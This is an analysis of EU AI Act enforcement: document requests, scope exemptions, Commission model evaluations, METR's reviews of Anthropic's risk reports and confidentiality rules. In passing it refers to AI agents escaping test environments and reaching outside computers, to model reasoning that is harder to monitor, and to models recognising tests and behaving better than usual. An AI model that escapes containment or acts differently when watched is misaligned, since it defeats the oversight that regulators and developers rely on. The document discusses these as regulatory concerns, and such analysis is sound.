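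Whether the company has to answer therefore depends on how the question is worded. It has to answer a factual question such as "In how many runs did the model leave its test environment?" It could decline to answer "Why did you release the model although you knew this breached Article 55?", because the question assumes the breach and any direct answer would amount to a confession. It could still list the evidence it considered before release.

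Many questions about AI safety fall between these two. For example, the AI Office might ask why the company considered the remaining risk acceptable. A truthful answer could reveal poor reasoning, but the company could still defend its decision. If a company could refuse to explain its safety measures whenever the explanation was embarrassing, its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks would have little effect. The *Orkem* objection is therefore likely to block only a few badly worded questions, which the Commission can usually rewrite.

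### Models that never reached the EU market

A provider may have a much stronger objection if the request concerns a model it has never released. The Act applies to providers "placing" general-purpose models on the EU market. Its coverage of AI systems is broader, because it also applies when a company puts a system into service, which can include using the system in-house. Read literally, the rules for general-purpose models therefore don't cover a model that only the developer's staff use.

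Developers can also rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), Scannell also said legislators never foresaw agents escaping during tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

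The dispute matters most for the Hugging Face breach, because an unreleased model played a part in it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act.

#### The case for covering internal models

A company can place a model on the market without selling access to it. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* lists examples from the Commission's guidelines, including using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

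Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* illustrates the difference with two companies. A financial company develops a model that recommends investments and is used only by its staff. The model still counts as on the market because it is essential to the service that clients receive. Another company uses its own model to summarise work and draft internal reports. That model is outside the Act because no client depends on it and it does not affect individuals.

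AI developers are harder to classify. If a lab uses an unreleased model to monitor its public chatbot for misuse, the model may well be essential to the service. If researchers use the model to suggest ideas for the next generation of models, the link to customers is weaker, although those ideas may end up in a product.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives another argument that most internal use of advanced models could fall within the Act. Staff can do little with a model until the company builds it into an AI system, and under a recital in the Act, the model counts as being on the market once the company puts that system into service. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act could then cover a company's internal use of a simple AI system but not of its most powerful one.

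This argument depends on where the model is used, because the Act defines putting a system into service for the provider's own use as use "in the Union". A lab whose staff use a model only in San Francisco can reply that it has not put the model into service under that definition. The argument is stronger against a company whose researchers use the model in Paris or Dublin.

#### What the research exemptions cover

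A second exemption, in Article 2(6) of the Act, covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer might argue that its research model qualifies because of both its name and its purpose.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow because the word "sole" excludes a model with several purposes, and a recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He compares this distinction to the EU's chemicals law, REACH, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and in small quantities. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would probably be exempt, but a large model that helps to improve a company's next product would not. The comparison is useful, but courts don't have to follow it when they interpret the AI Act.

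Article 2(8) is broader in that it also covers product research, but it protects only the period before release or entry into service. Pistillo takes release to include release to the company's own staff. Apollo Research's summary of his work gives training a base model and then improving it as examples of exempt work. On his reading, the exemption would no longer apply once employees start using the finished model for their ordinary work.

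Article 2(8)'s exception for testing in real-world conditions can be hard to apply. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on HealthManagement.org, points out that modern AI research often blurs the line between laboratory work and real-world testing. For example, a developer may regard a test as laboratory work even though the agent being tested can browse the live internet and reach other people's computers.

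#### When an agent escapes

The Commission seems to favour a different argument. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why regulators should care, but it has little support in the text of the Act. The exemption ends when a company releases a model or puts a system into service, and an escape is neither. The Commission would have a stronger case if it showed that the company was already using the model internally in a way the Act covers.

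It could also ask whether the research model is separate from a released one. If both came from the same large pre-training run, they would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and OpenAI would find it harder to say that the research model had never reached the market.

The likely result depends on how the company used the model:

| Model | Chance that a scope objection succeeds |
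|---|---|
| Already on the EU market, with a request for test results from before its release | Very low, because the provider must document that testing |
| Unreleased version from the same pre-training run as a released model | Low |
| Never released, but essential to a service for customers in the EU | Low |
| Never released, used for everyday work by staff in the EU | Uncertain |
| Never released, used only in tests outside the EU | Good |
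| Small model made solely for scientific research | Very good |

The first row matters most in practice. Article 2(8) exempts testing itself before a model goes on the market, but once the model is on the market, its technical documentation has to cover how the provider tested it. A provider that released a model in April therefore can't use the exemption to withhold a bad test result from March.

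Even a company with a good objection should expect preliminary questions. The AI Office can hardly tell whether a model is outside the Act without knowing who used it, where, and for what purpose. A company that also has models on the market would probably have to answer those questions, but could reserve its position on the rest.

### Conflicts with foreign law

When the US government objects to an EU regulator's request for a document, an American developer's legal position depends on whether a law forbids the disclosure or the government only opposes it.

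Suppose a developer and a US government laboratory test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the government classifies some of the results. Sending those results to the AI Office without permission could be a crime in the United States, and the developer can reasonably argue that the EU should not force it to commit one. It can also point out that the Code allows redactions in a Model Report where national security laws require them.

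But Article 91 contains no such exception. The EU treaty provision that lets states withhold information for security reasons protects EU members, not the United States. If foreign laws could cancel EU duties, any government could shield its companies by passing a secrecy law. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in *Aérospatiale* (1987), when it held that a French law against disclosing evidence did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it.

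The duty to reply would therefore probably remain, but the Commission would have good reason not to impose a large fine, because a company that obeys a criminal law is less blameworthy than one that hides a bad test result. The company should name the law, identify the passages it covers, apply for permission to release them and send everything else. The two governments could also settle the matter directly. Article 78(5) allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which it has adequate confidentiality arrangements.

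An informal request from a government is a much weaker ground for refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic could follow the White House's request to hold back models from the UK AI Security Institute without breaking British law. If the White House asked a company to withhold documents that the Commission had demanded under Article 91, the company would be choosing to breach EU law by following the request. It might fear losing government contracts, but that isn't a legal ground for refusing the Commission.

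Export controls can be hard to classify. The temporary American ban on exporting an earlier generation of Mythos was legally binding, but a ban on exporting a model does not necessarily cover a report on the model's test results. Some American export rules do cover technical information, so the developer would have to check the exact terms of the order before relying on it.

### A request for red-team results, line by line

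Imagine an American developer with one model on the EU market. It also has a research model from a separate training run, which it has used only in tests in the United States. The AI Office sends it a request under Article 91 to assess whether it properly evaluated and reduced the systemic risks of the released model. The request has eleven lines:

| What the AI Office requests | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
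| Results of every red-team round on the released model, including rounds before release | Must supply | They bear directly on Article 55, and the research exemption does not cover records that the provider must keep |
| The exact prompts that defeated the safeguards | Must supply | Danger is a reason for secure delivery, not for refusal |
| The design of the filter that those prompts defeated | Must supply | The company can mark it as a trade secret |
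| The testers' reports, with their names | May redact | The AI Office can assess the tests without the names, unless it explains why it needs them, for instance to check independence |
| A researcher's memo recommending a delay, copied to an in-house lawyer | Must supply | *Akzo Nobel* excludes in-house lawyers, and *Orkem* does not protect existing documents |
| Board minutes that include advice from an independent Brussels law firm | May redact | Privilege covers the advice but not the rest of the minutes |
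| An explanation of why the company "failed to meet its duties" | May contest | The question assumes an infringement, although the company must still supply the facts |
| Every staff message from the past three years that mentions testing | May contest | The request is too broad, so the company should offer narrower dates and search terms |
| Red-team results for the research model | May contest | The model may be outside the Act, unless it shares the weakness under investigation |
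| Results that the US government has classified | May contest | The company should name the law, seek permission and send the unclassified results |
| Unclassified results that a US official has asked the company not to share | Must supply | No law forbids disclosure |

The research model's results are the hardest to judge. The AI Office has a good claim to them if the same attack worked on both models, and a weaker claim if they concern an ability that only the research model has.

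The company should send the undisputed material by the deadline, even if it contests other passages. It should also list each passage it has withheld and give a specific reason. If it leaves out the board's legal advice or the classified results without saying so, the AI Office may take the reply as complete. The company could then face a case for giving a misleading answer, even if its objection to disclosing the passage was valid.

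## Checking the documents against the model

Even if a provider answers every question truthfully, the AI Office can still be unable to tell whether its model is safe, because the provider designed and scored the tests described in the documents and stopped testing when it thought it had learned enough. To find out whether a different test would give a different result, officials have to run it themselves, which Article 92 of the Act allows.

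### Why reading is not enough

Suppose a company asks its model 100 dangerous questions about biology. The model answers 40 correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses the other 50. If the company counts refusals as failures, the score is 40%. If it leaves them out, the score is 80%. If it assumes that the model could have correctly answered every question it refused, the score is 90%. The company could honestly report any of these figures, but an official who sees only one could badly misjudge the model.

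When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, as Martino Lena points out, on the assumption that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is the cautious choice, because it is more likely to overstate a dangerous ability than to miss one. OpenAI disclosed the choice in Astra's system card but did not set it apart from the surrounding technical details, and no rule required the company to do so.

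The decision to stop testing is harder to check. If testers attack a model's safeguards for two weeks and find no way through, the company can accurately report that, but nobody can tell from the report whether a third week would have changed the result.

Some choices would remain open even if officials repeated every test. OpenAI also wrote in the system card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating its alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Officials could measure how often the monitoring fails, but they could not determine from that how much failure is acceptable.

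### When the AI Office may test a model

Article 92, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, lets the AI Office evaluate a model for either of two purposes. The Office can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. This second kind of evaluation applies only to models with systemic risk, but it does not depend on an earlier request for documents. The Office must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation, but the Board cannot block it.

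Information can probably be insufficient even if the provider's answers were complete, though a provider might argue otherwise. For example, a company can fully describe a test of its safeguards and still leave officials doubting whether the testers were skilled enough, and no further document would settle the doubt. If the model poses systemic risk, the AI Office can avoid the argument by relying on its power to investigate such risks.

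The Commission orders access by a formal decision, which the provider can ask the EU courts to annul without waiting for a fine. This gives the provider a clearer route to court than it has with a document request. But bringing a case does not suspend the decision, so the provider still has to give access unless a judge orders otherwise. The maximum fine for failing to give access is the same as for ignoring a document request.

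As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had gone no further than requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was not yet known how the EU courts would treat a dispute over access to a model.

### What access the Commission can order

The Act mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send questions to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's procedural regulation of July 2026 is much more specific. The right-hand column below gives examples of how officials might use each kind of access.

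| Access | What officials could check |
|---|---|
| API | Whether the company's reported scores hold up, on the same questions or new ones |
| Internal access | How the model behaves in versions that only staff can use |
| Model weights | Whether further training brings out a dangerous ability or removes the safeguards |
| Source code | Whether a filter works as the Model Report describes |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the protections against theft of the weights are in place |
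| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | What happens inside the model as it answers, including any sign that it recognises a test |

The Commission can ask for any level of access the provider's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation requires it. The access must suit the purpose, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights just to repeat a multiple-choice test.

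The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. It can also set a minimum speed for sending questions to the model. This matters because if a provider let officials send only 100 questions an hour, a 50,000-question test would take almost three weeks of running day and night. The regulation also forbids any other technical constraint that materially impedes the evaluation.

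A provider could argue that the Commission went too far by adding model weights, which Article 92 does not mention, but this argument looks weak. An implementing regulation may only fill in the details of a law, but the Act's wording is open-ended, and source code, which it does mention, is also highly sensitive. The provider would have a stronger argument about how officials get access. A second copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, and officials may be able to do the same work on the provider's own servers.

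#### Turning off the provider's logs

Companies normally record how people use their models. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

If the provider could read the Commission's questions, it could train the model to do well on them, and the next evaluation would show an improvement that might not extend to other questions. The questions themselves may also be dangerous, for instance if a biological weapons expert helped officials write them.

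A company also uses its logs to detect intruders. With logging switched off, it might not notice if someone stole an official's login details during the evaluation, so the Commission would have good reason to keep its own records. Switching off logging also does not stop a model from recognising a test from the questions themselves and behaving better than usual.

#### What the access does not include

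Article 92 gives officials access to the model, but it does not let the AI Office compel the engineers who built it to give interviews. Officials would have to send written questions under Article 91 or rely on the voluntary structured dialogue. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies, which would go considerably further.

If officials find an urgent problem, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and the Commission must have preliminary grounds for believing that the provider broke the Act.

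### How the Commission chooses outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. It normally invites people or organisations to apply, and can keep a list of those it might use later. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or buy expertise through ordinary EU procurement.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It also looks at the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. It considers the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission too, presumably because an evaluator can come to depend on a regulator for work. The expert must declare their interests.

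None of these links automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict ban would have excluded many of the best candidates, because people have mostly learned to test advanced models by working for the companies that make them or with their cooperation. Without such a ban, a provider and the Commission can disagree about whether almost any experienced evaluator is eligible.

Providers can raise such concerns in writing, but they have no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to keep confidential information secure. It may also do so if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. That is a high bar, and a company that merely shows a plausible conflict of interest would not reach it. (The regulation refers to the wrong paragraph when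 it mentions these objections, which looks like a drafting slip.)

Before appointing an expert, the Commission also has to assess the expert's information security. A small university group may know how to test a model for hacking ability but lack a safe place to store the results.

### What METR learned from Anthropic's confidential reports

The best public evidence on what outsiders gain from confidential safety documents comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2026 it reviewed several risk reports that Anthropic wrote under its own safety policy. These reports serve a similar purpose to Model Reports under the Code.

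The first of these cases shows how much testing a model can add to reading its documents. Anthropic argued in its February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including the results of its own evaluations of the model.

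#### The October review

Anthropic published its next report in August, covering the period to 15 July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

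*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment, based on the internal version of the report. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

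After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding them, since an example of failed monitoring can help someone evade it. But withholding them gave public readers too favourable a picture. This is a strong argument for the Code's rule that the AI Office must get the Model Report without such redactions.

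METR's review was fairly lightweight and based on the document alone, and METR ran no tests of the model for it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it made no redactions, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic did not abuse its veto, since it let such a critical review appear, but outsiders can't know whether the veto made the reviewers more careful about what they wrote.

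#### Closer access in November

METR also had a team working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team did the work of about two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

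The team could compare Anthropic's private figures with its public wording. Publicly, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was not false, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

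In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. It adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by July.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted it. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work.

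Under Article 92 the AI Office would work on quite different terms:

| | METR's October review | METR's November assessment | Evaluation under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Agreement | Agreement | Commission decision, with possible fines |
| Material | Internal risk report | Internal data, private risk report and interviews | The model, with the access that the decision specifies |
| Can the company drop part of the work? | Yes | Yes | No, unless a court intervenes |
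| Who controls publication? | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic could redact non-public information | The Commission, within the Act's confidentiality rules |

METR might have trouble qualifying as one of the Commission's experts. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. The Commission could reasonably accept these precautions, but another company might object to an evaluator with such close ties to its rival.

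#### What a test of the model would miss

Documents can also reveal problems that a test would not. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In the August report, it disclosed that the filters had not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web counted 133 million such chats. An official who tested the public version of the model during those eleven months would have found the filters working normally.

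The AI Office could have found the gap by asking which groups of users the filters did not cover, or by using its access to the company's infrastructure to check. Either way, it would have needed to suspect that such a gap might exist. Reading documents and testing the model therefore work best together. Officials can use the documents to decide what to test, and unexpected test results to decide what to ask for next.

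### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The unit that would run these evaluations had just over 40 staff in June, by the Commission's own count. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 in late July. The difference may come from the dates or the ways of counting, and it matters little here.

METR's work gives a rough idea of what such a team can do. METR spent about 27 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) on one question at one company. If the AI Office did something similar at five companies for each of the four main risks in the Code (weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control), it would need about 550 person-weeks, or roughly 12 people for a year. That is about a third of the unit, and the same people also have to read Model Reports, handle incidents and prepare cases. By the time they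 finished, most of the companies would have released new models.

Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Commission replied that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that ENISA supports the Commission's digital department, including its specialised cybersecurity unit. This answer is reasonable for hacking risks but less reassuring about biological risks, and the number of staff alone does not show how many models the unit could test in a year.

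The office also took a long time to fill its top scientific posts. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in December that the office had only just appointed the head of its safety unit, a year and a half after opening. It still had no lead scientific adviser, a post that Euronews (2025) had described in May as focusing particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose models.

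The AI Office's lead scientific adviser is now Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, who took the post as the EU began to enforce the rules. He works on verification and control, including for systems whose behaviour is partly random, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. His field suits the job because the AI Office needs to know how much confidence a set of tests can justify.

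Outside help can make up for some of the shortage. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to help it assess risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. It can also draw on the scientific panel, whose 60 members have experience that includes technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). But AI Office staff still have to choose the tests, supervise the experts and judge whether their results would stand up in court.

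Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, described criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Article 92 partly provides the verification that the November open letter called for, because it is well suited to checking test results. It is less useful for checking computing power, because officials can't determine how much computation was used to train a model just by running it. They would need the provider's training records and someone who can tell whether those records are plausible.

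### A public list of safety decisions

Even with more staff and better tests, the AI Office would face judgements that testing cannot settle. Martino Lena proposes that the Office keep a public taxonomy, a structured list of the points at which developers must make such judgements. Providers would have to place their own decisions in the list and explain the principles behind them, but the Office would not tell them what to decide.

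One entry could be how a company treats refusals. OpenAI would state that it counts them as successes, while another company might say it leaves them out. Officials could see at once that the two companies' scores are not comparable. Over time, they could also see which company regularly makes unusual choices and ask it why.

Martino Lena proposes adding the taxonomy to the next revision of the Code and suggests it could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. The AI Office could write a first version without waiting for companies, since her examples all come from public documents. Signatories already have to record key decisions in their risk assessments, so the main change would be that the AI Office, not the company, decides which choices count as key.

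The proposal would bind only companies that sign the revised Code, so Meta could ignore it. A company that signs could also fill in every entry with bland wording. Martino Lena cites Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, and lists good faith, commercial judgement and outside pressure as possible reasons. A company asked to explain such a decision would probably mention only the most respectable reason.

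A list also can't include choices that nobody has thought of yet, and new kinds of model will bring new ones. Disclosing a poor choice wouldn't make it acceptable. Martino Lena deliberately leaves the choice to the provider because she considers fixed safety standards too optimistic while the technology moves so fast. If the AI Office thought a company had stopped testing too early, it would still have to show that the company had breached Article 55.

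Even so, the taxonomy would help the AI Office make better use of its limited testing capacity. If a company stated that it had stopped attacking its own safeguards after two weeks without success, officials could start their own evaluation from that point instead of repeating those two weeks.

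## How the documents must be kept and who else may read them

Article 78 of the Act sets out how authorities must keep documents such as a Model Report, which may stay in the AI Office's files for more than ten years. An expert on the scientific panel, an inspector in a member state or a regulator outside the EU may want to read the report in that time. Several laws govern who else may read such documents, and few of their rules require the provider's agreement.

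### Secrecy, security and permitted uses

*Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public and national security, classified information, and the conduct of investigations and legal proceedings. A company can therefore waive only the protection of its own secrets.

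Professional secrecy under the EU treaty covers more than trade secrets. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (2006), a case about a banking cartel, an EU court set three conditions for protection: only a limited number of people know the information, disclosing it is likely to cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. The results of a failed safety test could easily meet the first two. The third would be harder to meet if the company only wanted to hide a breach, because the court saw no reason to protect a fined company's interest in concealing the details of its offence.

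Someone harmed by a breach of secrecy can sue the EU for damages. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of the company's anti-competitive practices. The Commission later gave the company copies of some documents, which it used to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage. It also confirmed that professional secrecy covers information people volunteer, particularly if they ask for confidentiality. A provider that submits a Model Report under the Code would therefore be wise to mark it confidential. Damages would be little help, however, if a leak revealed how to make a weapon.

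Article 78 also requires "adequate and effective" cybersecurity but doesn't specify a standard. The Commission doesn't have to explain how it protects a provider's Model Report, although the provider must explain in that report which attackers it aims to keep away from its model's weights. The Commission's procedural regulation lets officials decide how a provider shares information live through an API and for how long. Officials could perhaps use this power to read the most dangerous passages on the provider's own servers, which would leave one fewer copy to steal. However, the provider might see what officials were reading, and officials would need a way to check that nobody had changed the text.

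The AI Office may use information about the AI systems it supervises only for the Act's purposes. Article 91 sets no such limit for models, but competition law offers a guide. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use what it finds in an inspection for a different purpose, though it may open a new inquiry to check something it happened to learn there. If a Model Report suggested that two developers had agreed not to compete, the Commission's competition officials could probably start an investigation and request the evidence themselves, but they couldn't simply add the report to their file.

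### When the AI Office has to delete a report

Authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Article 78 sets no fixed time limit and does not require authorities to tell the provider when they have deleted the data.

This duty is in tension with the time limit for fining a model provider. The limit is five years, but investigative steps can restart it, normally up to a total of ten years. If a breach continues, the five years begin only when the breach ends.

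Suppose the company in the earlier calendar releases its model on 1 March 2027 and never properly assesses one of its biological risks. The breach ends when the company withdraws the model on 1 March 2029.

| What happens | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|
| The breach ends on 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2034 |
| The AI Office requests documents about it on 1 March 2033 | 1 March 2038 |
| The AI Office makes another request on 1 March 2037 | 1 March 2039, because of the ten-year limit |
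| A court case over the Commission's decision then suspends the time limit for two years | 1 March 2041 |

In the last row the Commission would be relying on a Model Report that it received 14 years earlier.

A provider could object that officials do not need a document just because it might prove useful later. If that were enough, they could keep every file until they could no longer impose any fine, and the deletion rule would achieve very little. The Commission could reply that it obtained the report to check compliance, and that this purpose lasts as long as it can still punish a breach. It could add that its procedural regulation allows it to reopen a case it closed on the basis of misleading information, and that it would need the original report to show that the information was misleading.

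The Commission has the better argument for the report itself, but its case is weaker for the most dangerous attachments, such as a full list of prompts that defeat the safeguards. Once officials have checked such a list, they could delete it and keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that would reveal any later change. In a dispute, the provider could produce its own copy, and officials could use the fingerprint to confirm that it was the same file.

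That solution works only if the provider still has a copy. Under the Code, the provider's duty to keep technical records ends ten years after release, which is 1 March 2037 in the example, and the Code sets no separate period for the Model Report. The European Union's 2026 amendment lets the AI Office order the operator of an AI system to keep documents. The Act has no express equivalent of this power for models, so the AI Office should ask for a copy before the ten years end.

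The time limits also differ slightly for AI systems. The AI Office has five years to act against a provider of a system it supervises, but the amendment leaves the rules on what interrupts that period to a later implementing act. Until the Commission adopts that act, it is harder to calculate how long officials might need such a provider's file.

Each authority has to judge separately when to delete its copy. An inspector in Madrid who received part of a report to investigate a hiring tool must delete it when she no longer needs it for that case, even if the AI Office has good reason to keep the original.

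### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026. They may not take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Membership does not give them a general right to read providers' documents, so to get access they have to follow the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

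If the AI Office asks the panel, for example, whether a company's biological tests were hard enough, the Commission can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. If the rapporteur needs the test questions, at least a third of the panel (20 members when all 60 seats are filled) must first authorise a request for them. The request must name the rapporteur and contributors, state its purpose, and show that the rapporteur could not do the work without the questions and is asking for no more detail than necessary.

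The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide. It must take trade secrets into account. It can ask the rapporteur for more information, and the request does not count as complete until that information arrives. If the AI Office agrees, it may prepare a request under Article 91 for the Commission to send to the company. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also reports regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and its decisions.

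Before the panel can see the company's reply, its rapporteur must declare that they will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office may still refuse access if it sees a reasonably foreseeable security or confidentiality risk. If it is satisfied, it must provide a secure way to read the documents. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, and only for a limited time. The regulation sets no maximum, and the AI Office can extend the period if they justify a longer one.

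This procedure protects companies well, but it seems burdensome for advice that the AI Office itself has requested. Twenty experts must support the rapporteur's request before the AI Office considers whether to help. The requirement makes more sense when members start work on their own initiative, since it stops a single expert from trying to obtain a company's secrets out of curiosity.

None of this requires the company's consent. The regulation does not require the AI Office to tell the company which experts will read its answer, though the company may guess from the purpose stated in the Article 91 request. Companies can raise concerns about the independence of experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate their models, but the panel regulation gives them no similar right to comment on a rapporteur.

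Instead, the company has to rely on general safeguards. Panel members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, if this could affect their independence. The rule covers an expert's own contracts but does not expressly mention their employer's. This could matter if a member's organisation tests models for developers, although the member would have to declare the interest and the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns work. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, every member has signed a declaration of confidentiality. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it.

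The same page, which the Commission last updated on 5 November, lists Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, as a panel member. When working for the AI Office, he would presumably read reports under the rules for officials. As a panel member, he could read an answer requested for the panel only if he were a rapporteur or contributor.

#### Reports already in the AI Office's files

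The panel's access rules cover documents the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. They do not expressly cover a Model Report a company has already submitted, or an answer the AI Office requested for its own investigation.

This gap already matters. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents. Contributing questions does not give those members the right to read the replies. If the AI Office sent the requests for its own purposes, the panel's procedure does not clearly apply to the replies.

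The AI Office could argue that it may show existing documents to any panel member whose advice it needs, because members help apply the Act and are bound by professional secrecy. A company could answer that this would make the detailed safeguards easy to avoid. It would also put companies that cooperate at a disadvantage, because a report they volunteered would get less protection than one the Commission had to demand.

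The AI Office probably has the power to share existing reports with its advisers, but it would be sensible to apply the same limits on who may read them, for what purpose and for how long. It could skip the vote by a third of the panel, because that vote authorises a new demand to a company.

A simple majority of the panel, or 31 of 60 members, can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. If the AI Office then acts, its staff and the panel's chair arrange for a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the action. These advisers would almost certainly need to see some evidence, but the regulation does not specify how they would get access to it.

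### National authorities

A national authority has a stronger claim to information about a model, though it can obtain only part of what the AI Office holds.

Suppose an inspector in Madrid is investigating a start-up's hiring tool in March 2028. She suspects that it scores women's CVs lower. The tool runs on another company's model, and she wants to know whether that company found the same bias in its own tests. The start-up does not have the results, and the model's developer will not give them to her.

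Under Article 75(3) of the EU AI Act, an authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if it cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. It must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to get that information itself. The inspector should therefore keep a record of her requests to the start-up and the developer.

The AI Office must reply without delay and within 30 days. It has to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the hiring tool breaks the rules, which could include the bias tests and a description of the training data. The inspector would be very unlikely to receive a whole Model Report, because the model's biological tests and the developer's plans for the next six months would hardly be relevant.

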